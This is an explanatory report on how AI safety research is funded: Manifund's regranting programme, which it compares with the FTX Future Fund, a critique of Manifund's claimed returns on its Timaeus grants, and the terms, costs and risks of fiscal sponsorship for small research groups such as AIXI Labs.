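Manifund took the idea from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that depended on FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. *The Future Fund's regranting program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) announced 21 regrantors, with typical budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April 2022 the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. It did not publish their names. It paid them for their work, and paid more if it later funded a project they had started. Its staff screened recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

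By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. About two-thirds were for less than $50,000, mostly to individuals and new projects, and together these came to only $2 million. Eleven awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, including $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models.

In the fund's own review that month, its staff preferred regranting to their other grantmaking methods. They would not otherwise have known about most of the regranted projects, which seemed about as good as those they found in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call for applications. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down an offer from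 a law firm.

The staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. This suggests that regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects that the staff had not heard of. If so, a funder might get much of the benefit of regranting by asking well-connected people for tips and making the decisions itself.

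The Future Fund had more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could suggest grants but had no budgets. It assigned people to be recommenders or regrantors partly at random, so comparing the two groups could have shown what the budgets added. The fund planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but does not appear to have published one before it closed. By mid-June more than half its regrantors had made no grants, so giving people budgets does not guarantee that they will find the time to use them.

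When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's team resigned, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* found that some grantees still had no money the following spring. Others had received their grants but felt uneasy about keeping them, or feared having to repay them because FTX's new managers were recovering funds for creditors.

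More than 100 people had been deciding how to spend the Future Fund's money, but all of it depended on one business, FTX. Manifund's 2023 round had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since one anonymous donor gave $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million available. Manifund also had ties to FTX. Its parent, the prediction market company Manifold Markets, had received a $1 million investment through the Future Fund's regranting. In 2023 Manifund still held other Future Fund money, meant for a charity programme, and said it hoped to raise funds elsewhere because the ethics of spending the remaining money were "somewhat thorny".

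| Programme | Regrantors | Starting budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | More than 100 | $100,000 to a few million dollars | More than $100 million set aside; $31 million granted by mid-June |
| Manifund, 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000–400,000 | About $2 million planned |
| Manifund, 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | About $2 million granted |
| Manifund, 2026 plan | 10–15, or about 35 with more money | $100,000, or $50,000–200,000 | $2 million, or $5 million |

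### A regrantor's first $100,000

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Suppose a professional grantmaker gives away $30 million a year. She funds the best projects she knows of, then the next best, and ends the year paying for some that only just meet her standard. A regrantor with $100,000 needs only a couple of good ideas and may have had them in mind for months. The regrantor could be a worse judge overall and still make better use of the next $100,000.

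The argument is strongest if the professional grantmaker is running out of good projects. Coefficient Giving, however, is short of staff time rather than good projects, so its last $100,000 may go to something nearly as good as its first.

But a shortage of grantmakers' time is a good reason to recruit part-time grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that very few people can advise them. If 13 regrantors each worked Manifund's suggested minimum of five hours a month for the 15 months of the 2025 round, they spent 975 hours giving away $2 million. They would have granted about $2,000 per hour of work, compared with around $15,000 for a new Coefficient Giving grantmaker, so regrantors have time to look at much smaller projects.

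Regrantors may also hear about those projects sooner. A researcher notices which colleague writes unusually good code, or which student is about to take another job for lack of money. A large funder usually learns this only if the person applies, and people like Long may not apply. Regrantors can make an offer on the spot because they already have the money.

Manifund also thinks that large funders play "funder chicken", in which each waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money. A regrantor with a small budget to spend has less reason to wait. Big funders are getting faster, though. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. That is fast for $160 million, but too slow for small, urgent requests such as the $600 that Ryan Kidd of MATS granted as a regrantor in April 2025 so that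 someone could present a poster in Tokyo.

Publishing the reasons for a grant can bring in more money. Nanda gave $8,000 to start Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, mentioned the project in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest.

### Friends funding friends

Regrantors often get their useful knowledge from working closely with someone, which often biases them too. Manifund tells regrantors that good grants are often "local, small & fast". It was more excited when Evan Hubinger, an early regrantor, funded the people he mentored at MATS than when he funded MATS itself, which had more money and was better known. A mentor probably knows better than a committee how good his students are. But he also benefits if their work goes well, and he never meets the equally good students of mentors he doesn't know.

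The sharpest dispute over favouritism came when Manifund launched its programme in 2023. An anonymous commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who was in a relationship with Chen, had a $50,000 budget despite having no grantmaking experience. Chen replied that they had recently married, and that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her to build the website. He said that he and Weinberg had budgets to test the site by using it, and that the main donor had known in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said that she had been reluctant, but thought her role had greatly improved the site.

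Others in the discussion suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing. Chen disagreed, because that might pay for only a single grant. But about half the grants his regrantors made in the 2025 round were for roughly $5,000 or less, so $10,000 can pay for more than one. Weinberg's inexperience was a reason to give her a smaller budget, but she went on to be one of the four people who funded Timaeus, the grant that Manifund is proudest of.

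Manifund's rules on conflicts of interest seem to have become stricter. In what appears to be the older version, Manifund let regrantors give to their own projects but promised to examine such grants more closely. In the other version, regrantors can fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved with, but only "in certain circumstances", and they generally can't pay their own salaries. Manifund holds these grants to a more rigorous standard but doesn't explain what it is. Neither version has a specific rule for partners, housemates or colleagues.

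In practice, Manifund relies heavily on grantmakers disclosing their ties to recipients. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and an event venue, she noted that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Leech gave PIBBSS $25,000 in December 2025 and had earlier disclosed that he had volunteered on its admissions team. Donors can consider these ties when they decide whose budget to increase. Disclosure is less useful for stopping a bad grant, because the money may go out within days.

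Many regrantors have also received grants themselves. Regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023, and Hobbhahn, who runs it, got a budget of his own two years later. Manifund sees this as a strength because it gives people who have done well more say in what happens next, as when successful start-up founders invest in other people's companies. Unlike founders who invest their own money, though, regrantors risk only some reputation and a future budget. The people who join with their own money in 2026 will have a stronger reason to be careful.

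Regrantors who rely on a small network can miss good projects even when they act honestly. In 2023 critics complained that the regrantors seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America, and Manifund admitted that the group was centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America, but that this had almost no effect on what they funded. Regrantors have since funded at least one group far from California. Lyptus Research in Sydney, the second-largest recipient in the 2025 round, received $150,000 from Becker. He relied heavily on the opinion of METR colleagues, though, so the group was still close to his own network.

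### Thin checking and duplicated effort

If regrantors really spent 975 hours on the 2025 round, they spent an average of less than seven hours on each of its 146 grants, including the time spent on proposals they turned down. That is more than enough for a $600 travel grant, but it might be too little for the largest grant, the $200,000 that Nanda gave to Forethought, which researches how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda already knew Forethought's work and had asked it to apply, but he alone decided on his share.

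Some funds use committees instead. In the 2023 discussion, a former member of the Long-Term Future Fund said he made better grants in a team and liked how that fund averaged its members' votes. Chen answered that teamwork takes time and that he would rather move quickly on grants below about $20,000. That is sensible for small grants, but about $845,000 of the 2025 money, over 40 per cent of the total, went to ten grants of $50,000 or more. Getting a second opinion on those ten would not slow the programme down much.

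Regrantors sometimes avoid duplicated work by following one another. Hubinger was the first to back Timaeus, and Weinberg and Kidd added money because he had endorsed it. Manifund thinks the regrantors' public comments then helped Timaeus win a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Following others saves time if the first regrantor is right, but support from four regrantors and a large fund may then reflect fewer than five independent opinions.

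A bigger risk is that regrantors fund work that a large funder would have funded anyway. The regrant then mostly saves the large funder money, and the regrantor's donor has in effect given to whatever that funder supports next. Manifund wants to avoid this, and tells regrantors that large funders should already know about an organisation that has raised more than $1 million.

Some of the 2025 money nevertheless went to well-known organisations. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026, the most of any project in the round. One of the five, Ethan Perez, said its work had been among the biggest influences on his own research. Lightcone is also well known, but two regrantors who gave to it said that it struggled to get funding from the usual sources.

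### What $5.1 million bought

By mid-2026 Manifund's regrantors had given about $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, according to its public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400. Manifund's website lists a newer total of $5.64 million, nearly a third of the $18 million Manifund has sent to projects through all its programmes.

The grants in the 2025 round varied widely. Kidd made 38 of the 146, mostly for a few thousand dollars each. Regrantors paid for software that tests AI models, a musical about AI safety, and travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. They also gave $100,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to machines. Manifund does not officially restrict causes, so a little money went to projects with no obvious connection to AI, including $8,000 for videos about free speech in the UK. Three of the first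 ten regrantors announced for the round do not appear in the list of grants, but Manifund still gave away nearly all the money.

The dashboard is a good record of where the money went, but it doesn't show what the projects achieved. As evidence of results, Manifund points to a few early grants whose recipients became successful, above all Timaeus.

### Did $143,000 become $7.6 million?

Timaeus studies how the internal structure of neural networks develops during training. It began as a six-month project, and in August 2023 four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first research funding. SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. In 2025 Coefficient Giving added grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads.

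Coefficient Giving confirms that it approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant to date. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund estimates what the first regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and the regrantors had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, compares that with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, and multiplies the regrants by the result:

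- 20 per cent of $160 million is $32 million.
- $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
- $143,000 multiplied by 53 is about $7.6 million.

This is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting by then, so it concludes that this one success more than repaid the whole programme. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on several generous assumptions.

Resolution is certain to receive only $108 million of the $160 million grant. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Based on the $108 million alone, the regrants would be worth $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget.

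The 20 per cent is a guess, which Manifund considers conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the rest from the UK's AI Security Institute. But Coefficient Giving names only Irving in its announcement. If it would have given him nearly as much without Timaeus, the right share could be 5 per cent or less.

Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund treats each year's donations as one round of investment and assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same proportion of itself each time. If that proportion was 20 per cent, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each have cut a 2023 investor's stake to 80 per cent of its previous size. She would have been left with 51 per cent of her original stake, worth $3.9 million instead of $7.6 million. If Timaeus had sold more than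 about 12 per cent of itself each year, the stake would be worth less than the regranting budget.

| Share of the grant credited to Timaeus | Full $160 million | Certain $108 million only | Full $160 million, after 20% dilution a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.91 million | $1.29 million | $0.98 million |
| 10% | $3.82 million | $2.58 million | $1.95 million |
| 20% | $7.63 million | $5.15 million | $3.91 million |
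| 50% | $19.08 million | $12.88 million | $9.77 million |

A deeper problem with the comparison to shares is that people buy shares because they expect to receive profits or sell to somebody else, while a non-profit has no owners and Coefficient Giving can't sell its grant. The $160 million is what Coefficient Giving is willing to spend on research, and it doesn't measure what the research has achieved. If Resolution spent all of it and discovered nothing, the regrants would still have "grown" 53-fold by Manifund's method. No market set the figure either, since Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with.

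Manifund uses the calculation to argue for impact markets, in which later funders would repay people who backed a successful project early. The prospect of repayment could give small donors a good reason to fund projects first. *What happened to impact markets* suggests that charitable founders could get many of the same benefits by setting up ordinary companies, because company law already has ways to decide who owns what.

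### What would have happened to Timaeus anyway

The regrants can be credited with the full $7.6 million only if Timaeus would never have existed without them. But its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the money made a real difference and let the group start "months earlier" than it otherwise would have. SFF gave Timaeus more than three times as much within a few months, though the regrantors' endorsements probably helped it get that money.

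MATS can also claim credit for Timaeus's success, since Hoogland also credits it with speeding up the group's research agenda. If MATS and Manifund each claimed all of Timaeus's value, donors who added the two claims together would count it twice.

Suppose the regrants let Timaeus start three months earlier. It raised about $600,000 in 2023, so three months of its work at that rate would cost $150,000, roughly what the regrantors paid. In that case they got fair value for their money, but not a 53-fold return. They did much better if, without the regrants, Resolution would also have started three months later, or the founders would have given up and taken other jobs.

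Manifund also values those months because of a forecast it cites called AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. Having a safety method three months sooner could matter a great deal then. But a head start in 2023 may have disappeared by that point, since research groups also lose months to failed experiments, hiring and lack of computing power.

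### The other successes

The table gives the rest of Manifund's list.

| Recipient | Regrants | Situation at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long | $7,200 | About to look for jobs | Founded Eleos AI, which assessed the welfare of a Claude model |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | No earlier funding | Made interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Six months into independent research | Released SAE Lens, an interpretability tool; now at the UK's AI Security Institute |
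| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Project by a PhD student and an undergraduate | Became a standard test of dangerous knowledge in AI models |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Part-time, with a budget of $35,000 a year | Has five full-time staff and reports on Chinese AI |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Eight staff, and $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF | Has grown to about 40 people |

Apollo is the weakest example of a project others had missed. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given it $2 million, so under Manifund's later guidance Apollo would have been too large for an ideal regrant. Manifund admits this grant is less exciting than some of the others. It estimates a tenfold return, based on its own guess about how much Apollo raised from investors in 2026. Hobbhahn has also credited MATS with making Apollo possible, so again more than one organisation can claim credit.

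The smaller grants are better evidence. Long was unsure about asking for a desk, so he was unlikely to apply to a large foundation. ChinaTalk had never had outside funding, and the regrants, worth more than a year of its budget, allowed its founder to do less paid consulting. In both cases a regrantor probably found something that other funders would have missed or reached much later. Neuronpedia is harder to judge because it started as a game and changed direction after getting the money. The regrantors may have recognised a capable founder, but they could not have foreseen the tools he would build.

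The seven recipients, including Timaeus, received about $741,000, all in grants from 2023 and 2024. That is roughly a quarter of the $3.1 million that regrantors had given, across 185 grants, before the 2025 round. Manifund says nothing comparable about the other $2.4 million. To help choose its examples, it asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the grants, and used the top five and the eighth.

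Manifund defends this approach by arguing that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few big successes can justify many failures. This is right in principle, since if one grant really did add more than $5.2 million of value, the programme would be worthwhile even if every other grant had achieved nothing. But the argument depends on what would have happened to a handful of projects without the money, which makes the missing evidence about the hits more serious.

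A list of successful grants also doesn't show that regrantors are good at choosing. Coefficient Giving's yearly spending on AI safety is on course to be about six times what it was in 2024, so almost any competent group that has survived since 2023 would now find it easier to raise money. Manifund needs to compare its regrantors' grantees with other groups from the same period, just as an investor's returns are judged against the market's.

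### How an outsider could check

Most of the public evidence about regranting comes from the organisations that ran it. The Future Fund reviewed its programme after a few months, too early to know how the projects would turn out. In 2025 Manifund promised that a full review of its regrants would come soon, and in 2026 it listed its successes in an appeal for donations.

Manifund's openness would make an independent review fairly easy. A reviewer could pick 50 of the 185 older grants at random and match each with a similar proposal from the same period that no regrantor funded. She could then find out what both groups had done since and where else they had asked for money. At five hours each, the 100 projects would take one person about three months.

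The comparison would be imperfect, because regrantors presumably chose the better proposals. But if most of the unfunded projects had found money elsewhere within a few months, regranting would mainly have saved time. If many had disappeared, regranting would look much more valuable, especially where the reviewer could see no obvious difference in quality between them and the funded projects. Coefficient Giving and SFF could help by checking their records and saying which of the 201 projects they had never heard of, had rejected or were about to fund.

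## How does fiscal sponsorship work, and what does a research group give up for it?

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar run AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI. It has grants from the UK's Alignment Project and from AISTOF, the pooled fund for urgent gaps, and PrincInt is its fiscal sponsor. This means the three theorists don't have to set up a charity or learn to handle payroll tax. In return, a sponsored group usually pays its sponsor a percentage of its income and gives the sponsor final control over its money.

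### Two ways to borrow a charity

American sponsors mostly use two arrangements, and refer to them by the letters the lawyer Gregory Colvin gave them in a book on fiscal sponsorship. In Model A, the comprehensive form, the project becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro, a charity that hosts AI safety projects, generally works this way. According to its *FAQs*, a new project legally becomes Ashgro's own, and Ashgro hires the project's leader as an employee.

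In Model C, the pre-approved grant form, the project stays separate from the sponsor and might be a company, an informal group or one person. The International Documentary Association (IDA) uses this form for films. Its *General Information FAQ* explains that film-makers sign an agreement with IDA and then raise donations, which donors pay to IDA in support of the film. The sponsor passes the money on as grants, usually after taking a fee. Like any charity that receives an earmarked grant, it must keep the final say over each payment.

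If a research group orders $80,000 of computing and can't pay, under Model A the supplier would pursue the sponsor, because the sponsor signed the contract. Under Model C it would pursue the group, or the researchers personally if they had never set up a legal entity.

Ownership of the research depends mainly on who employs the researchers. An employer normally owns the code and data that its staff produce, so under Model A the sponsor owns them unless the agreement says otherwise. This hardly matters for a published paper, but it matters more for unpublished code, a web address or the group's name, which the founders will want to take with them if they leave.

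| | Comprehensive (Model A) | Pre-approved grant (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | The sponsor | The project |
| Who signs contracts? | The sponsor | The project |
| Who is liable? | The sponsor | The project, though the sponsor answers for how it grants charitable money |
| Who owns the results? | The sponsor, unless the agreement differs | The project, unless the agreement differs |
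| How does the project leave? | It moves its staff, money, contracts and results to a new charity or another sponsor | The agreement ends, and the sponsor grants or reassigns whatever money is left |

Under Model C, the project must handle most of its own administration, including payroll and tax returns. An individual may also owe income tax on the grant. Model C can suit a researcher with six months of funding and no staff, and Manifund's payments to individuals are closer to this form. A group that wants to employ people in two countries will usually need Model A.

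Leaving is harder under Model A, because the project has to replace everything the sponsor provided. SPARC, a coalition of research libraries, left its sponsor, the New Venture Fund, in June 2025. It first incorporated in Washington, DC, and applied for charitable status, which it expected to take six to eight months (SPARC, 2025). It hired one company to handle payroll, benefits and compliance, and found accountants and lawyers. While it waited for approval, it could operate and could move its membership dues and some grants immediately, but some funders set conditions on their grants until the tax authorities approved its charitable status.

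A group should settle these questions before it joins. Paris (2024), in *Inside the Murky, Labyrinthine World of Fiscal Sponsors*, advises new projects to get a written agreement on the fee, when they will spend the money they raise, and how and when they can leave. A research group would also want the agreement to cover who gets its code.

### The sponsor's daily work

Guides such as Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) give the usual list of a sponsor's duties, from bookkeeping to tax filings. A job advertisement from Ashgro gives a better idea of what these involve, because all its examples are tasks that staff had done.

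Ashgro sends invoices to the UK government and uploads another invoice to a procurement website every month. Its staff tell researchers which expenses a grant allows, then check the claims. When one project awarded prizes, they had to work out how much tax to withhold from the winners. They also had to find out why money from a set of grants was not arriving, and agree with the project's staff on how to cope with the cash shortage that the grant conditions had caused.

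Some funders pay out a grant only after the work is done or the money is spent, but researchers expect their salaries every month. A fiscal sponsor can cover the gap if it has enough reserves. Otherwise, it may have to ask the group to delay a hire, and using another project's money would put that project at risk.

Visas are another reason to join an organisation that already exists. A three-person group that wants to hire a machine learning researcher from abroad needs an employer with the right to sponsor her. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team had helped with 32 successful visa applications in the UK and the US. The team doesn't say how many applications failed, and it doesn't guarantee success.

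The researchers still have to raise their own money. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Rethink Priorities offers to coordinate and review grant applications, but it won't write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf. Donors also want to know what the research has found, which only the group can tell them. The sponsor shows that the spending matches the grant.

### Terms at four sponsors

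The table compares four organisations that sponsor AI safety groups. None of them appears to have announced that it is closing its programme.

| Sponsor | Fee | Main services | Sponsees, past or present | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% for new projects | Employment, accounts, visas, recruitment, events, management training | Apollo Research, Epoch, ERA, Truthful AI | Work must fit its mission, and funding must be in hand or expected |
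| Ashgro | Usually 5–10% of project income | Accounts, legal and tax compliance, HR, an online view of the balance | Timaeus, AISafety.info | AI safety projects that are small or temporary |
| SparkWell | 7% of money raised or received | Employment, accounts, company card, monthly meetings, help founding a charity | AI Safety Brazil, Open Memetics Institute | Must become independent within 24 months |
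| PrincInt | Not published | Compliance checks, contracts and accounts | AIXI Labs | Not published |

According to Paris, American fiscal sponsors usually charge about 7 to 15 per cent of a project's revenue. Ashgro sets its rate according to a project's size, complexity and number of employees, and its lowest rate is below that range. Rethink Priorities' fees start near the top of the range. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* also lists Convergence Analysis as a sponsor, which has hosted Modeling Cooperation and a team in Oxford.

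Rethink Priorities charges about twice as much as SparkWell but does much more. By the end of 2025 it had completed 16 hiring rounds for sponsees, taken on 114 staff and organised 20 events. A founder who has never hired anyone might think this help is worth an extra 7 per cent, but a mathematician who works alone and needs only a salary and a laptop would be paying for services she doesn't use.

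The team's figures give a rough idea of what the fee has to cover. By the end of 2023, Rethink Priorities had spent $5.1 million on behalf of its projects since 2022, and two years later the total was $19.7 million. If every project had paid 14 per cent on the $14.6 million spent in between, the fees would have come to about $1 million a year, though older projects may have paid lower rates. The team had five staff at both dates, so that is around $200,000 per person, which must also cover lawyers, software and insurance. Not all the figures are reliable, since the number of people the team recruited directly is 42 at both dates, although the number of completed hiring rounds rose from four to 16.

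SparkWell, a programme of the charity Anti Entropy, expects its projects to become independent. It offers places for 6, 12 or 24 months (*Accelerate your nonprofit's path to impact*). A separate agency, Impact Ops, does the bookkeeping. From the start, each project meets monthly with a SparkWell adviser who helps it prepare to leave and tracks its progress. This suits a group that expects to grow, but is a poor fit for a team of three that wants to stay that size.

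Being accepted by a sponsor may be harder than paying its fee. SparkWell accepts only projects that have funding, are well advanced in raising it, or can show that talks with a funder will very probably succeed. It also investigates applicants and their donors. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects, about one for every 13 enquiries. Many of those enquiries may have come from groups that found another sponsor or never raised any money.

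### Who does what at AIXI Labs

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learner, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is precise enough for researchers to prove things about. AIXI Labs studies versions of the model that might be safer, and hopes to apply the best ideas to agents built on language models.

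This small group depends on at least four other organisations, and PrincInt helps it in two ways.

| Organisation | What it does for AIXI Labs |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute | Gives a grant |
| AISTOF | Gives a grant |
| Coefficient Giving | Funds Wyeth |
| PrincInt, as sponsor | Provides a legal home and checks that spending follows the law and the grant terms |
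| PrincInt, through the PIBBSS Fellowship | Supports two fellows, Mikhail Mironov and Damini Kusum, who work with the group |
| AIXI Labs itself | Chooses the research, the staff and its own fellows |

AIXI Labs is growing in ways that create work for a sponsor. It has advertised for a research scientist in London or Berkeley to join its three-person core team, at £120,000 to £160,000 a year. It also runs fellowships every quarter. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Fellowship* gives the stipend as roughly £5,000 to £10,000, with optional help to move to London. For each fellow, somebody has to work out whether the stipend is taxable and whether the fellow needs a visa.

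PrincInt's 2026 job notices suggest how it handles such questions. In July it advertised for a compliance manager who would spend about half the job on US law, 40 per cent on UK law and 10 per cent on other countries. It wanted someone who knew US and UK law well enough to tell which documents need a lawyer. PrincInt could sponsor a visa for the manager in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, so it could presumably do the same for a scientist at AIXI Labs.

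PrincInt employs its people through Deel, a payroll company. In the US, Deel shares an employer's duties with PrincInt and runs payroll and benefits. Overseas, Deel can be the legal employer, which lets PrincInt hire in countries where it has no office. If sponsees' staff go through the same system, a researcher might take scientific direction from Wyeth, get her salary from a grant in PrincInt's account and have Deel's name on her contract. When something goes wrong, she would need to know which of the three can fix it.

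The manager would also build a central list of all PrincInt's active contracts, with renewal dates and payments, and help make its HR and compliance more professional. PrincInt was therefore still improving its basic systems while already hosting groups in two countries. This is common in organisations that have grown fast, but a group considering sponsorship should ask how much of the work has been done.

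PrincInt doesn't seem to have published its sponsorship agreement, so it isn't clear which model AIXI Labs is under. The compliance manager would check sponsees' work and how they bring in new staff, which sounds more like Model A than Model C, where a sponsor would mainly check how its grants were spent.

### When does it pay to leave?

A sponsor charging 7 per cent takes $42,000 a year from an annual budget of $600,000, and one charging 15 per cent takes $90,000. The group should allow for this fee when it applies for grants. At 15 per cent, it must raise about $706,000 to have $600,000 left for research.

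An independent charity has to do the sponsor's work itself. PrincInt's compliance manager would earn $55,000 to $75,000, so $65,000 is a reasonable salary for an operations manager at a small charity. Payroll taxes and benefits might add 20 per cent, bringing the cost to $78,000. Accountants, an audit, insurance and software could easily cost another $25,000, though this is a guess and would vary a lot by place. The total is $103,000 a year, or $64,000 if a half-time manager is enough.

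| Sponsor's fee | Cost on a $600,000 budget | Leaving pays above this budget, with a full-time manager | Leaving pays above this budget, with a half-time manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $42,000 | $1.47 million | $914,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $1.03 million | $640,000 |
| 14% | $84,000 | $736,000 | $457,000 |
| 15% | $90,000 | $687,000 | $427,000 |

A group with $600,000 is therefore better off staying with a sponsor that charges 7 per cent. At 10 per cent, independence would cost about the same. At 14 or 15 per cent, the group could save money by leaving, but only if half a manager's time is enough.

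Founding the charity might cost another $10,000 with a lawyer's help, though the application fee is only a few hundred dollars. If a group with $1.2 million left a sponsor that charges 10 per cent and hired a full-time manager, it would save $17,000 a year and recover the $10,000 in about seven months.

Many groups hire an operations person while they still have a sponsor. Apollo Research, for example, had a chief operating officer while Rethink Priorities was hosting it. Such a group already pays the salary, so leaving adds only the $25,000 for accountants and other expenses. If the sponsor charges a 10 per cent fee, leaving saves money once the group's budget exceeds $250,000. This estimate is too optimistic for most groups, because the operations person would have more to do after leaving and might need help.

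A sponsor that charges 10 per cent takes $30,000 for handling a $300,000 computing bill, even though the bill may involve only a single invoice. Six researchers on $50,000 each would cost the group the same fee but give the sponsor far more work. A group that spends heavily on computing therefore has reason to ask for a lower rate on it, which Ashgro's sliding scale might allow.

Delay can hurt a group more than fees. A group with an annual budget of $600,000 does $50,000 of research a month. If its funder won't pay until the tax authorities approve the charity, and approval takes the six to eight months SPARC expected, the group postpones $300,000 to $400,000 of work. It can still expect the money, but a researcher who needs a salary may take another job in the meantime. The wait is shorter if the funder accepts a pending application, and approval generally applies from the date of incorporation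 if the charity files within 27 months. American charities that expect to receive less than $50,000 a year can use a simpler form, but a group of this size is too large to qualify.

Sponsors also have queues. Tides Center, a large American sponsor, takes new projects four times a year, and in 2026 it allowed ten to eleven weeks between the application deadline and the start date. SparkWell quotes a project leader who got started "in a matter of weeks". Joining a sponsor therefore usually saves several months, if the sponsor has room.

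### Who has the last word?

Rethink Priorities promises that founders keep their autonomy, but it may have to overrule them even if the promise is sincere. Under Model A, the sponsor employs the staff and owns the money, so its board is responsible if a project breaks the law. A big lawsuit against one project could also drain the reserves that protect the others. Sponsors are therefore cautious, and may restrict how a group hires, travels, runs events or spends its money.

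Some of the rules are ordinary, such as Rethink Priorities' policies on harassment and conflicts of interest, which it expects sponsees to follow. Other rules can affect a group's work. Ashgro can't host anyone who supports a candidate for office, and it can do only a limited amount of lobbying. A group that studies AI policy could publish an analysis of a bill under Ashgro, but it would need to be careful about campaigning for the bill.

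Slow payment is probably a more common complaint than interference. Paris warns of sponsors that take on projects for the fees, then process donations slowly because they have too few staff. A group can guard against this by asking for written service standards. CS&S, which also uses the comprehensive model, promises in *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* to reply within one business day and provide a plan for solving the problem within three. The four AI safety sponsors do not seem to publish comparable promises, although Ashgro lets project leaders check their balance online.

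Outsiders also learn less about a sponsored group than about an independent charity. The sponsor files one tax return for all its projects, so a donor can't use it to look up what a particular group's director earns or who funds the group. Craig Cichy, who runs a sponsor called the Social Impact Fund, told Paris that oversight is stronger under sponsorship, because a sponsor has an experienced board and an audit every year. A sponsored group can therefore get more scrutiny from an auditor than a three-person charity that has no audit, even though it discloses less to the public.

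Sponsorship is more awkward when the sponsor has its own opinions about the research. Some alignment researchers doubt that AIXI is the right model to study, because it treats reward as something to maximise, whereas the people who train real systems use reward to signal what they want. Others worry that a better theory of powerful agents could help companies build them. If PrincInt's research staff came to share these doubts, AIXI Labs could end up arguing about its agenda with the organisation that pays its salaries and sends it fellows.

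Nothing suggests that this has happened, and PrincInt set out to support unusual theoretical work. But its several roles give it more ways to pressure a group than a sponsor that only keeps the books would have. AIXI Labs has some protection because its grants come from outside funders, who could agree to move the grants to another sponsor.

Rethink Priorities has a milder version of the same problem. It supported the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI team. When IAPS prepared to leave, partly because it needed different operational support, Rethink Priorities announced a new AI strategy team. It explained that IAPS concentrates on policy in Washington and that plenty of other work remains. That is fair, but a sponsor with a research team in the same field may ask the same donors for money as the groups it sponsors.

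### When a sponsor closes

Open Collective Foundation, an American sponsor of community projects, grew quickly. *OCF Slow Down* announced that the foundation would accept no new projects until the end of February 2024 so that it could serve its existing ones better. One group replied that it had been waiting months to apply and hoped to do so within weeks. That February, the board instead announced that it would dissolve the foundation.

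Open Collective Foundation's projects had about seven months to leave. The foundation reported in October that it had ended sponsorship on 30 September, after closing in stages (Open Collective Foundation, 2024). Two core employees had helped projects through the closure. One left in June, and the other stayed as the only employee to handle the finances and paperwork. It is hard to find out how many projects moved to another sponsor, became independent or gave up.

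This was an orderly closure rather than a bankruptcy, but the timing was still difficult. A project that applied for its own charitable status on the day of the announcement could still have been waiting for a decision when its sponsor stopped operating. Moving to another sponsor would have been quicker, but it can leave a small project with hundreds of hours of work on contracts, payroll and grant transfers just as its old sponsor is losing staff. Researchers on work visas may have an extra problem, because a visa often depends on a particular employer.

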